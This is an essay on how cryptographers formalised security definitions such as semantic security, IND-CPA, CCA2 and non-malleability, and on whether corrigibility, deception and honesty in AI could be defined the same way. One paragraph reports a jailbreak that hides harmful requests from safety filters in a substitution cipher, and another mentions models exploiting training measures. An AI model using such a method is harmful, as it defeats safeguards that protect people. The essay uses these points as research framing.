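# How cryptography refined its security definitions, and whether alignment properties can be defined the same way

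## What a security definition is made of

Cryptography is the study of methods, such as encryption and digital signatures, for protecting information against people who try to read, alter or forge it. A security definition states mathematically what such a method, called a scheme, must achieve and against whom. An adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme within stated limits on time and access. Since 1982, cryptographers have written such definitions for many goals. They have also rewritten many of them, sometimes because an attack showed that a definition was too weak or because a proof showed that no scheme could satisfy it.

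Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have names for the properties they want but few definitions that a cryptographer would accept. Whether they could develop such definitions the way cryptographers did depends a good deal on what a cryptographic definition contains.

### Definition before scheme

*Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) describes how cryptographers worked before 1982. They picked a problem, devised a scheme to solve it, and waited to see whether anyone found an attack. If someone did, they patched the scheme and waited again. Phillip Rogaway, of the University of California, Davis, helped write several of the definitions now in use. He had pointed out the weakness of the old method in an earlier essay, *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), which said that confidence in a scheme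 could come only from the failure of smart people to break it. An unbroken scheme might be strong, or it might never have attracted anyone skilled enough to break it.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, reversed the order of work by starting with what encryption should achieve. An adversary who sees the encrypted message should learn nothing about its contents, not even the answer to one yes-or-no question. They wrote that this notion "needs to be formalized", and their formal version grew into what cryptographers now call semantic security. They then built a scheme and proved that it met the definition.

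Goldwasser and Micali's proof assumed that a certain question about arithmetic is hard to answer. Given a number N that is the product of two primes, and another number q, the question is whether some perfect square leaves the remainder q when divided by N. For N = 15, anyone can check by hand that 4 qualifies, since 2² = 4, and that 2 does not. When N has hundreds of digits and its prime factors are secret, there are many values of q for which nobody knows an efficient way to answer the question on an ordinary computer. They showed that anyone who could extract a fact about a message from its encryption could use the same ability to answer it.

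A proof of that form is a reduction, which turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution of a problem assumed to be hard. The assumption is unproved, and the guarantee lapses if someone finds a fast method for the arithmetic. Reductions let cryptographers concentrate their scrutiny on a few hard problems instead of spreading it over every new scheme. Some of these problems are old; Gauss discussed this one in 1801. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) call the arrangement a win-win because either the scheme is secure or somebody has solved a famous problem.

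### The four parts

Every definition in this tradition begins with syntax, which specifies a scheme's algorithms and their inputs and outputs. The definition then sets out the adversary's permitted moves, such as what it may see, what it may ask for and how long it may run, and a condition for winning. The permitted moves and winning condition together make up a security game, a precisely stated contest between an adversary and a scheme. The last part is the advantage, a number for how much better the adversary does in the game than it could by guessing. In *Cryptography and AI*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Goldwasser's colleague at MIT, presents everything after the syntax as questions about the adversary: what access it has, what its goals are and what measures its success.

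A small example shows all the parts in use. Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, devised it around the time of the 1982 paper, and Rogaway uses it in both of his essays.

Computers often need more random bits than they have. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. Its syntax requires only a function G that takes n bits and returns N bits, where N is larger than n. A function that returns 200 zeros for every 100-bit seed is therefore a pseudorandom generator, though a useless one. Rogaway wants the syntax to allow this, because one cannot specify how well an object should perform before settling what the object is.

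The measure of quality has to capture "looks random", which can't be judged by inspecting single strings. A fair coin is as likely to produce a particular jumble of zeros and ones as a row of zeros of the same length, even though most people would call the jumble more random. Also, for any fixed string, there is a trivial program that recognises it. Blum, Micali and Yao instead made randomness a property of the process that generates the strings, and tested it with a pair of games. The player is a distinguisher D, an algorithm with a button that it may press any number of times.

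- **Game 1.** At each press, the game draws a fresh random seed s of n bits and gives D the string G(s).
- **Game 0.** At each press, the game gives D a string of N truly random bits.

D has to work out which game it is in, and it finishes by outputting 1 for game 1 or 0 for game 0. Its advantage against G is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

The subtraction ensures that a distinguisher gains no advantage by guessing. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 is right every time in game 1, but it outputs 1 just as often in game 0, so its advantage is zero. If D's advantage is negative, swapping its answers makes it positive. Goldwasser and Micali had built the same correction into their definition for encryption. If a fact about the message holds with probability p anyway, an adversary has an "ε advantage" only when it guesses that fact correctly with probability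 greater than p + ε.

Against the generator that always returns zeros, D needs only one press. It outputs 1 if the string is 200 zeros, and 0 otherwise. In game 1 it always outputs 1. In game 0 the string is truly random, so D outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1, so the generator fails the definition.

Rogaway mentions another bad generator, which writes its 100-bit seed twice. Its output would look random at a glance, since each half is random. But a distinguisher that compares the two halves has advantage 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because the halves of a random 200-bit string match with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The definition covers every pattern that some feasible algorithm can detect, so nobody had to anticipate repetition or rows of zeros when writing it.

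Without the word "feasible", no generator would meet the definition, because a distinguisher with unlimited time can beat any of them. It takes one string, computes G on all 2ⁿ seeds, and outputs 1 if the string is among the results. Its advantage is at least 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᴺ, which is never below one half. For n = 100, a machine that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

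### Choosing the adversary's goal

The generator's distinguisher does little except press a button. Definitions for other objects involve more choices, which Rogaway illustrates with the blockcipher. A blockcipher, such as the widely used standard AES, uses a secret key to scramble fixed-length blocks in a way that the holder of the key can undo. Rogaway lets the adversary choose any block, see the scrambled version, and choose the next block based on the answer. This is called a chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA.

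The goal is harder to choose. Preventing an adversary from recovering the key is not enough to make a blockcipher secure. A blockcipher that ignores its key and returns every block unchanged meets that standard, because its outputs don't depend on the key, yet it hides nothing. Cryptographers settled on a goal that is much easier for the adversary to reach, which is to tell which of two games it is playing. In game 1, the adversary queries the blockcipher under a random key. In game 0, it queries a randomly chosen rearrangement of all possible blocks. If the cipher returns every block unchanged, the adversary needs only one query to tell the games apart.

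A definition is stronger when the adversary's task is easier, because a scheme that withstands that adversary also withstands adversaries with more ambitious aims. Rogaway defends the definition on practical grounds, even though hardly any real attacker can have arbitrary blocks encrypted on request. AES appears to meet the definition, so it is not too demanding. Designers can use it to build simple, provably good schemes, while weaker definitions, closer to what real attackers can do, have not proved useful for building anything. The game is meant to be a pessimistic test rather than a realistic model of an attacker, and it should be judged by what people can do with it.

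### When is a scheme secure?

An advantage of 0.9 is bad and one of 2⁻⁴⁰ is good, but the definition so far sets neither the largest acceptable advantage nor a limit on how long an adversary may take. Cryptographers handle this in two ways.

The older one is asymptotic. It requires a scheme to be defined for every value of a number n, the security parameter, which sets the scheme's size. For a generator, n is the length of the seed, so G must now accept seeds of any length. For many schemes, n is the length of the key. Reasonable adversaries are those whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. An advantage ε(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial, meaning that for every c > 0 there is a K such that ε(n) < n⁻ᶜ for all n ≥ K. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but n⁻¹⁰ is not, since it fails the test at c = 11. A generator is secure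 if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage against it. Cryptographers then call its output indistinguishable from random bits, and they use the same word for any two situations that no efficient adversary can tell apart with more than negligible advantage.

This classifies a scheme as either secure or insecure, but the condition concerns only what happens once n is large enough. K may be enormous, so a scheme can satisfy the condition and still be worthless at every key length that anyone uses. The definition also fits poorly with a cipher like AES, which comes in a few fixed sizes and has no n to increase.

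Mihir Bellare and Rogaway promoted the alternative, concrete security, which reports the advantage that an adversary with given resources can obtain and lets the user decide whether it is small enough. Theorems then relate one advantage to another. Suppose a reduction shows that an adversary's advantage against some encryption scheme is at most 2²⁰ times the advantage that a comparable adversary can get against the blockcipher inside it. If the advantage against the blockcipher is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the advantage against the scheme is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, which a bank may find too high. An asymptotic statement omits such a factor if it grows only polynomially.

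Rogaway points out that the core idea is the same in the asymptotic and concrete styles, and with a little practice one can translate results between them. He still thinks the choice mattered, because years of purely asymptotic work put practitioners off and left questions of efficiency unasked. The concrete style seems to fit AI more naturally, because a trained model is a single finished object, like AES, and there is no obvious parameter to send to infinity.

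### Three words from alignment

Informally, an AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. AI companies want this property in case they fail to give a system good values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models ranks safety above the model's own ethics because the company worries that its attempts to instil good values will fail. Corrigibility requires less than obedience. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of that constitution, asks the model not to undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable rule against undermining the "chain of command", the order of precedence among instructions from the company, developers and users. Neither developers nor users can switch that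 rule off.

Informally, to deceive someone is to intentionally make them believe something false. Developers want to keep deception out of their models because, as Anthropic argues, people will need to trust what increasingly capable systems say about the world and about themselves. Anthropic's definition adds that the person has not consented to the false belief and would not consent if they understood what was happening. It also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as possible means of deception.

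Honesty is asserting only what one believes, while accuracy is asserting what is true. A model that repeats an outdated population figure it has no reason to doubt is honest but inaccurate. Developers want honesty because it makes a model's statements dependable. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a basis for "trust and predictability" and lets only an explicit instruction override it.

By the standard of Rogaway's essays, these are the kind of descriptions a textbook gives before the actual definition. They specify no syntax, permitted moves or numerical measure. They also rely on words like "believes" and "intentionally", whose use is fairly settled for people but much less settled for a program that computes probabilities for the next word.

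Vaikuntanathan drew this contrast in a talk on cryptography and AI, which he appears to have given to fellow cryptographers in late 2025. He described ways to get harmful requests past the filters that guard AI models. In one, the attacker writes the request in a simple substitution cipher, which the model decodes but the filter does not. This worked on commercial systems, including Gemini and DeepSeek. He noted on a slide that these were all attacks, "but we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". Cryptographers worked in much the same way before 1982 as people who patch a filter after each attack and wait for the next.

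In the abstract for a July seminar, Vaikuntanathan (2026) says that cryptography's lasting contributions include frameworks that made "seemingly nebulous ideas" such as privacy and knowledge precise, and he sees a role for these frameworks in trustworthy AI. In the MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list as an open difficulty how to formalise "doing what humans want" so that the formal version holds up under optimisation and as models grow more capable. Training optimises a model for whatever measure its developers choose, so the model can learn to exploit any gap between that measure and what they intended. The question is whether anyone can define an AI model's knowledge, corrigibility, deception and honesty using a syntax, a game and an advantage, and whether counterexamples would lead to better definitions, as they did in cryptography.

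## The first definitions of secrecy in encryption

Encryption already had one mathematical definition of secrecy before 1982. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published it in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Suppose an eavesdropper thinks that a general will send "attack" with probability 0.7 and "retreat" with probability 0.3. Encryption has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted message, or ciphertext, gives the eavesdropper no reason to change those numbers. For every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

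Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m].

This has to hold however much computing power the eavesdropper has.

The one-time pad achieves perfect secrecy. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which of the sixteen possible messages was sent, because each one leads to 1101 under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely.

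Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Decrypting a ciphertext under every possible key gives at most one message per key, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some message never appears and an eavesdropper can rule it out. Two people must therefore share a gigabyte of key in secret before they can exchange a gigabyte of data. They can't reuse the key, because combining two ciphertexts made with the same pad cancels the key and shows where the messages differ.

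In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without sharing a secret key. Each user publishes an encryption algorithm and keeps the matching decryption algorithm private. Perfect secrecy is then impossible, because an eavesdropper with unlimited time could run the public algorithm on every possible input until the output matched the ciphertext. Diffie and Hellman wanted encryption to be a trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret. By that standard, a scheme is secure if an eavesdropper can't feasibly recover the message.

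### Poker by telephone

Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979), in *Mental Poker*, asked whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game of poker over the phone, without cards. They proved that this is impossible for players with unlimited computing power, then gave a protocol that relied on a problem real players could not feasibly solve.

In the protocol, the cards are numbers and the players agree on a prime p. Each player has a secret exponent k, which shares no factor with p − 1, and encrypts a card x as xᵏ mod p, the remainder when xᵏ is divided by p. When both players have encrypted a card, they can remove their layers of encryption in either order. Bob encrypts the whole deck, shuffles it and sends it to Alice. She picks five cards for Bob, who decrypts them. She picks five more for herself, adds her own layer and sends them to Bob. He removes his layer and returns them,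 and she removes hers.

Richard Lipton soon noticed that the encrypted cards leak information. If p = 23 and Bob's exponent is 3, he encrypts each card by cubing it modulo 23. The card 2 is a square modulo 23, since 5² = 25 leaves remainder 2. Its encryption is 2³ = 8, which is also a square, since 10² = 100 leaves remainder 8. The card 5 is not a square, and neither is its encryption, 125 mod 23 = 10.

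The same thing happens with every exponent the protocol allows. If x = y², then xᵏ = (yᵏ)², so squares stay squares. Decryption also raises numbers to a power, so encryption can't turn a non-square into a square, because decrypting it would then give a square instead of the original card. When the modulus is prime, squares are easy to recognise. Modulo 23, the 11th power of a square is 1, and the 11th power of any other card is 22.

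Alice can't read the cards in Bob's shuffled deck, but she can see which are squares. If most of the aces and kings have square numbers, she can deal squares to herself and the rest to Bob. The players could prevent this by using only squares as cards. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* describes two more ways to cheat when players implement the scheme carelessly. One works if p − 1 has a small prime divisor, and the other works if the cheater has extended the cards' names with random-looking bits he chose.

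Bob's encryption was still unbroken by the test of whether an eavesdropper could recover the message. Goldwasser and Micali, who wanted a poker protocol that leaked nothing, compared that kind of protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Family and close friends will still recognise the wearer, and strangers can still see the wearer's height and hair colour.

An encryption scheme that is hard to break for random messages may still be easy to break for messages of a special form, such as English sentences. Michael Rabin's variant of RSA encrypts a message m as m² mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who could decrypt even a small share of random messages could factor N. The proof squares a random number i mod N and gives the result to the decryption program. The square has four square roots, so when the program returns one, half the time it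 is neither i nor −i, which is enough to factor N. This method fails if the program decrypts only English sentences. The roots of a random square are almost never English, so the program almost always returns nothing. If i is chosen to be an English sentence, the program returns that same sentence, which doesn't help factor N. Rabin's proof therefore doesn't rule out that someone could read everyone's English mail without being able to factor N.

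Height and hair colour stand for partial information, such as the squares in Bob's deck. Goldwasser and Micali gave another example. For a suitable number g and a large prime p, nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from gˣ mod p. But the last bit of x is easy to find, because gˣ is a square mod p exactly when x is even. A sender who encoded a yes-or-no answer in that bit would always reveal it.

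### Semantic security

The 1982 definition covered only yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute from the message. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) extended it to any function of the message, even one that no algorithm can compute, and introduced the name "semantic security."

As in 1982, the adversary gets no credit for what it could guess without the ciphertext. It knows how likely each message is, so its best guess is the most likely value of f(m), which is right with probability

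p_f = max over v of Pr[f(m) = v].

A scheme with public encryption algorithm E is semantically secure if, for every way of distributing the messages, every f and every efficient adversary A,

Pr[A(E, c) = f(m)] ≤ p_f + ε(n),

where c is an encryption of m and ε is negligible. The adversary may even choose f after studying E. In words, whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext, it can also compute without it. Goldwasser and Micali described this as Shannon's perfect secrecy restricted to adversaries with limited computing power.

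The blog post *Psst---It's The Definition* (2013) replaces p_f with the success rate of a second algorithm, A′, which never receives the ciphertext. If A′ does almost as well as A, the ciphertext gave A almost no advantage. A′ is a simple case of a simulator, an algorithm that reproduces what an adversary can do without access to the secret.

### The indistinguishability game

The 1984 paper contains a second definition, polynomial security. Cryptographers now call it indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA, and usually write it as a game.

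1. The game generates a public key and a private key, and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary, which can now encrypt anything it likes, chooses two messages m₀ and m₁ of equal length.
3. The game picks one of them at random and gives the adversary its encryption, c.
4. The adversary outputs 0 or 1 as its guess.

Its advantage has the same form as the distinguisher's advantage against a pseudorandom generator:

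Adv(A) = Pr[A outputs 1 | c encrypts m₁] − Pr[A outputs 1 | c encrypts m₀].

The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only negligible advantage. The messages must have equal length because a longer message normally has a longer ciphertext, so an adversary could otherwise win by comparing lengths.

No deterministic scheme, meaning one that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, can meet this definition. The adversary encrypts m₀ itself, then outputs 0 if the result equals c and 1 if it doesn't. Two different messages can't share a ciphertext, because the receiver couldn't tell which one was sent. The adversary is therefore always right, and its advantage is 1.

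The original RSA scheme is deterministic, so it fails this definition. An eavesdropper can recover the message whenever few messages are possible. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, gives the example of a sender whose message is a number from 0 to 10. The eavesdropper encrypts all eleven numbers and checks which result matches the ciphertext. Applications that need deterministic encryption have to use weaker definitions.

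### Encrypting with coin flips

Goldwasser and Micali made encryption probabilistic, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts and the sender picks one at random. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver publishes N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit b, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with N. Sako (2005), in *Goldwasser-Micali Encryption Scheme*, gives the ciphertext in one formula:

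c = yᵇx² mod N.

A 0 therefore becomes a random square and a 1 becomes y times a random square, which is never a square.

With N = 77, which is 7 × 11, and y = 6, a sender who picks x = 2 encrypts 0 as 4 and 1 as 6 × 4 = 24. With x = 3, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 54. Even with so small an N, each bit has fifteen possible encryptions. The receiver, who knows the factors, checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7, where the squares are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing 24 by 7 leaves 3, which is not a square, so the bit is 1. Dividing 9 by 7 leaves 2, which is a square, so the bit is 0.

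If y were a square modulo just one of the primes, anyone could tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 by computing the Jacobi symbol, which is quick and doesn't require the factors. Because 6 is a non-square modulo both 7 and 11, the Jacobi symbol is the same for both.

The proof that this scheme meets the IND-CPA definition turns an attack on whole messages into an attack on a single bit. Suppose an adversary outputs 1 with probability 0.2 when it receives an encryption of 000, and with probability 0.8 when it receives an encryption of 111. Changing the first message into the second one bit at a time, through 100 and 110, raises the probability by 0.6 over three steps, so at least one step raises it by 0.2 or more. If that is the step from 100 to 110, where only the middle bit changes, anyone who has a number with Jacobi symbol 1 can put it in the middle position, encrypt a 1 before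 it and a 0 after it, and run the adversary on the result. The output predicts whether the number is a square better than guessing would, which contradicts the assumption that this problem is hard. For longer messages, the advantage on a single bit is at least the advantage on the whole message divided by the number of bits, so if the whole-message advantage is not negligible, neither is the single-bit advantage.

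The scheme is wasteful, because every bit of the message becomes a number about as long as N. With a 2,048-bit N, a message of 100 characters takes up about 200 kilobytes. But the scheme showed that the definition could be met, given the assumption about squares.

### Why the two definitions agree

Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme meeting the indistinguishability definition is semantically secure. *Psst---It's The Definition* also credits them with the converse, but Sloan credits them only with the first result. The converse appears in Sloan's master's thesis, which Micali supervised. Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1988) published a journal paper on the equivalence of the two definitions, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*.

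Sloan's direction, that semantic security implies indistinguishability, has a short proof. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁. Let a sender choose between those two messages with equal probability, and let f(m) = m. Nobody can guess f(m) with probability better than one half without the ciphertext, but the adversary can with it, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

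For the 1984 direction, suppose an adversary A can guess f(m) from an encryption of m with probability noticeably above p_f. If A is given an encryption of some fixed, unrelated message r instead, its answer has nothing to do with m, so it matches f(m) with probability at most p_f. A must therefore behave differently on encryptions of r than on encryptions of many of the other messages. But f may be impossible to compute, so one can't check whether A's answers are correct. Goldwasser and Micali instead ran A many times on encryptions of m and of r, and looked for an answer v that came up noticeably more often for one than for the other. Testing whether A answers v then helps tell the two messages apart.

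Sloan found that the two definitions, as originally written, were not equivalent. They allowed a scheme to take the probability of each message as an input. He imagined a scheme that behaves normally unless all n-bit messages are equally likely, in which case it sends the all-zeros and all-ones messages unencrypted. An adversary in the indistinguishability game picks those two messages and wins. But the scheme is still semantically secure, because for n = 100 a random message is one of the two with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, far too rarely to help anyone guess f(m). Sloan fixed this by requiring a scheme to work without the probabilities. The same encryption then has to protect a sender who chooses only between all zeros and all ones, so the counterexample fails both definitions.

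With that repair, cryptographers could use each definition for what it does well. Semantic security captures what users want from encryption, but it is awkward to prove because it ranges over every distribution and every f. *Psst---It's The Definition* points out that the indistinguishability game has neither, and that its benchmark is always one half. A designer can therefore prove that a new scheme meets the indistinguishability definition and get semantic security from the equivalence theorem.

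Sloan also took the agreement as evidence that the definitions were right. He included a third definition, by Andrew Yao, from information theory. In Yao's definition, Alice wants to send Bob a batch of messages using as few bits as possible, and the encryption is secure if she can't use fewer even when she and Bob both have the ciphertexts. After similar repairs, this turned out to be equivalent to the other two, even though all three had started from different ideas. Similar agreement between definitions of an alignment property such as honesty would also be evidence that those definitions were right.

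However, agreement among the definitions can't reveal an assumption they all share. Sloan noted that the adversary's messages can depend on the public key but not on the private one, so Goldwasser and Micali's proof no longer applies if a user encrypts the private key. All three definitions also assume that the adversary only listens and never gets anyone to decrypt a ciphertext for it.

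## Security against chosen-ciphertext attacks

An attacker can sometimes get a ciphertext decrypted by sending it to someone. *IND-CCA security*, a chapter of an RWTH Aachen lecture script, gives the example of a mail server that receives encrypted messages of the form "to: [name] [body]". If the server has no user of that name, it replies "Invalid user: [name]". If the sender encrypts each bit separately, as in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, an attacker who intercepts a message can move the encrypted body to where the name belongs and send the result to the server. The server then replies with an error message that contains the decrypted body. The scheme still meets the IND-CPA definition, because that definition considers only adversaries who eavesdrop.

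### Letting the adversary request decryptions

Cryptographers strengthened the definition by letting the adversary submit any ciphertexts it likes, after receiving the public key, and see their decryptions. The rest of the game is the same as in IND-CPA, and the ciphertext whose message the adversary has to guess is called the target ciphertext. The game has two versions, which differ in when the decryptions stop.

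- **CCA1.** In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung let the adversary request decryptions until it sees the target. Cryptographers nicknamed this a lunchtime attack, after someone who uses a colleague's computer while the colleague is out.
- **CCA2.** In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary continue afterwards, so that it can base its requests on the target. It may submit any ciphertext except the target itself.

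The resulting definitions are IND-CCA1 and IND-CCA2.

In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) conceded that the CCA2 adversary looks artificial, because someone who can get other ciphertexts decrypted could presumably get the target decrypted too. They replied that protocols for agreeing on a shared key effectively create the situation that CCA2 models, and that schemes meeting the stronger definition are harder for protocol designers to misuse.

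### Altering a message without reading it

In 1991, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor proposed a different requirement, that encryption be non-malleable. This means that nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message is related to the original message in a known way.

ElGamal encryption, named after its inventor Taher ElGamal, is malleable. Take the prime 23 and the number 2, and let the receiver's private key be 6. The receiver publishes 2⁶ mod 23 = 18. To encrypt the message 3, a sender picks a random exponent, say 4, and computes two numbers:

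- 2⁴ mod 23 = 16
- 3 × 18⁴ mod 23 = 3 × 4 = 12.

The ciphertext is (16, 12). The receiver computes 16⁶ mod 23 = 4 and divides 12 by 4 to get 3.

An attacker who knows none of this can double the second number. Doubling 12 gives 24, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, so the new ciphertext is (16, 1). The receiver again computes 4 and divides 1 by 4 modulo 23, which gives 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves remainder 1. The attacker has turned an encryption of 3 into an encryption of 6 without learning either number. If the message were a sealed bid in an auction, a rival could use this method to submit a bid twice as high without seeing the original.

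Cryptographers believe that ElGamal meets IND-CPA for large primes if all messages are squares, a restriction that prevents the leak that undermined mental poker. But it fails IND-CCA2. Modulo 23, where 3 and 6 are both squares, an adversary with the target (16, 12) can double the second number to get (16, 1), submit that for decryption, receive 6 and halve it to recover the message, 3. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme has the same weakness, since multiplying a ciphertext by the public number y flips the encrypted bit.

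Dolev, Dwork and Naor defined non-malleability with a simulator. Bellare and colleagues gave an equivalent definition that needs only a game. The adversary chooses a way of drawing messages at random and receives the encryption of a message x drawn that way. It then outputs a relation R and one or more new ciphertexts. With a single new ciphertext, which decrypts to x′, its advantage is

Adv(A) = |Pr[R(x, x′)] − Pr[R(z, x′)]|,

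where z is a second message drawn in the same way and kept hidden. Subtracting the second probability removes any credit for relations that hold by luck. In the ElGamal example, let the adversary draw x from the eleven nonzero squares modulo 23 and let R mean "x′ is twice x". The relation always holds for x and holds for z with probability 1/11, so the advantage is 10/11.

### How the six definitions relate

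Two goals, indistinguishability (IND) and non-malleability (NM), combine with three attacks (CPA, CCA1 and CCA2) to give six definitions. For each pair of definitions, Bellare and colleagues either proved that any scheme meeting one also meets the other, or built a scheme that meets one but not the other.

| A scheme that meets | also meets |
|---|---|
| IND-CCA2 | all the others |
| NM-CCA2 | all the others |
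| NM-CCA1 | NM-CPA, IND-CCA1, IND-CPA |
| IND-CCA1 | IND-CPA |
| NM-CPA | IND-CPA |
| IND-CPA | none of the others |

One of their counterexamples shows that IND-CCA1 doesn't guarantee even the weakest kind of non-malleability. It builds a new scheme from any scheme E that meets IND-CCA1. The new scheme encrypts each message twice with E, once unchanged and once with every bit flipped, and sends both ciphertexts. The receiver decrypts the first half and ignores the second. For example, a ciphertext of 1011 is E(1011) followed by E(0100). Anyone who swaps the halves gets a valid ciphertext of 0100, so the new scheme is malleable.

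The scheme still meets IND-CCA1. The proof follows the one for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, but changes an encryption of m₀ into one of m₁ half by half instead of bit by bit. An adversary that could tell the two encryptions apart could be used to attack E. The attack answers the adversary's decryption requests by having the first half of each submitted ciphertext decrypted under E. The argument fails in the CCA2 game because the adversary can swap the halves of the target ciphertext, request the decryption of the result, and flip the bits it gets back to recover the message.

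Non-malleability prevents an adversary from producing a ciphertext related to its target, but decryption requests can still break a non-malleable scheme, because a request may reveal the key instead of the message. Bellare and colleagues described a scheme whose decryption algorithm returns a random string v when given a certain string u from the public key, and returns the private key when given v. Two requests break the scheme, but an adversary that can't make requests never learns v, and the scheme meets NM-CPA. The researchers first tried a version that returned the private key in response to u, but couldn't prove that it was non-malleable.

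Under CCA2, indistinguishability and non-malleability are equivalent. An adversary that can produce a ciphertext whose message is related to the target's can have that ciphertext decrypted and check whether the result is related to m₀, which helps it identify the target's message. Conversely, an adversary that can identify the target's message can encrypt a related message, such as the same one with every bit flipped. Bellare and colleagues took the strength of IND-CCA2 as evidence that it was the right version to concentrate on, and proposed that "CCA" alone should mean CCA2.

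### Trivial wins

If the CCA2 adversary could request the decryption of the target ciphertext, it would beat every scheme. The definition must exclude such trivial wins, which reveal no weakness in the scheme. The non-malleability game needs a similar rule, because the adversary could otherwise return the target unchanged and name equality as the relation.

*An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019) describes two ways to exclude such wins. The definition can forbid the move, or permit it but give the adversary no credit. *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (Rogaway and Zhang, 2018) argues that both approaches can produce complicated or unconvincing definitions. It suggests that the game instead withhold any answer that would reveal, through the scheme's correctness alone, which game the adversary is playing.

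The exact wording of a security definition affects which schemes satisfy it. Suppose a scheme adds a random bit to each ciphertext and the receiver ignores it. Anyone can flip that bit to get a different ciphertext of the same message. Bellare and colleagues noted that this is a successful attack under their definition of non-malleability, but Dolev, Dwork and Naor's original definition did not count it as one. CCA2 forbids the adversary from requesting decryption only of the exact target ciphertext, so the adversary can flip the useless bit, request decryption of the result and win. Some cryptographers consider this too strict and have written relaxed versions of CCA2.

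The timing of the ban on decrypting the target also matters. For example, a scheme might have a secret password w and include a scrambled form of it in the public key, so that senders can recognise w but not work it out. The scheme encrypts w as a single star and encrypts every other message securely. If the ban starts only once the adversary sees the target, the adversary can first request the decryption of the star and learn w. It then submits w and some other message as its pair. If the target is a star, the message is w, and otherwise it is the other message, so the adversary always wins.

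The adversary has found a real weakness, and the usual CCA2 rule counts its attack as a success because it never requested the target's decryption after seeing the target. If the rule also covered earlier requests, the adversary would be disqualified whenever the target was a star. That happens half the time, so the adversary would do no better than guessing, and the scheme would count as secure.

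A game that defines deception in AI models would also have trivial wins. An adversary could get a false statement from almost any model by asking it to play a character who lies. But a rule that excluded all role-play could also exclude cases in which a model used the role to deceive its user.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

Many people considered chosen-ciphertext attacks a theoretical concern, because the definitions assumed an attacker could obtain complete decryptions. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Daniel Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that one bit of information per ciphertext was enough for an attack.

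His main example was SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections. A browser picked a random secret, put it into a format called PKCS #1, encrypted the result with the server's public RSA key and sent it. Both sides then derived their session keys from the secret. The formatted message consisted of the bytes 00 and 02, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the secret. If the decrypted message didn't have this format, the server sent an error message and closed the connection.

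RSA encrypts m as mᵉ mod N, where e is public. An attacker who has recorded a ciphertext can multiply it by sᵉ for any number s, which turns it into an encryption of ms mod N. ElGamal is malleable in the same way. If the server accepts the altered ciphertext, the attacker learns that ms mod N begins with 00 and 02, and so lies in a narrow range.

As a small example, suppose the modulus is 1,000 and the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299. The original message m must be in that range. If the server also accepts 5m mod 1,000, then 5m must be between 1,200 and 1,299, which leaves only 240 to 259 for m. More accepted multiples narrow the range until one number remains.

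Bleichenbacher estimated that, with a 1,024-bit key, a server might accept about one random number in 360,000. The attack may need three such acceptances, which take about 1.1 million requests. By then the attacker knows enough to choose multipliers that are likely to work, and each halving of the remaining range takes about 11 requests. The total is roughly 2²⁰, or a million, requests. In Bleichenbacher's tests against a simulated server, with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million requests. Hal Finney checked three real SSL servers for him and found that two gave away enough information for the attack to work. Bleichenbacher added that a server might leak the same bit through its response time even if it always sent the same error message.

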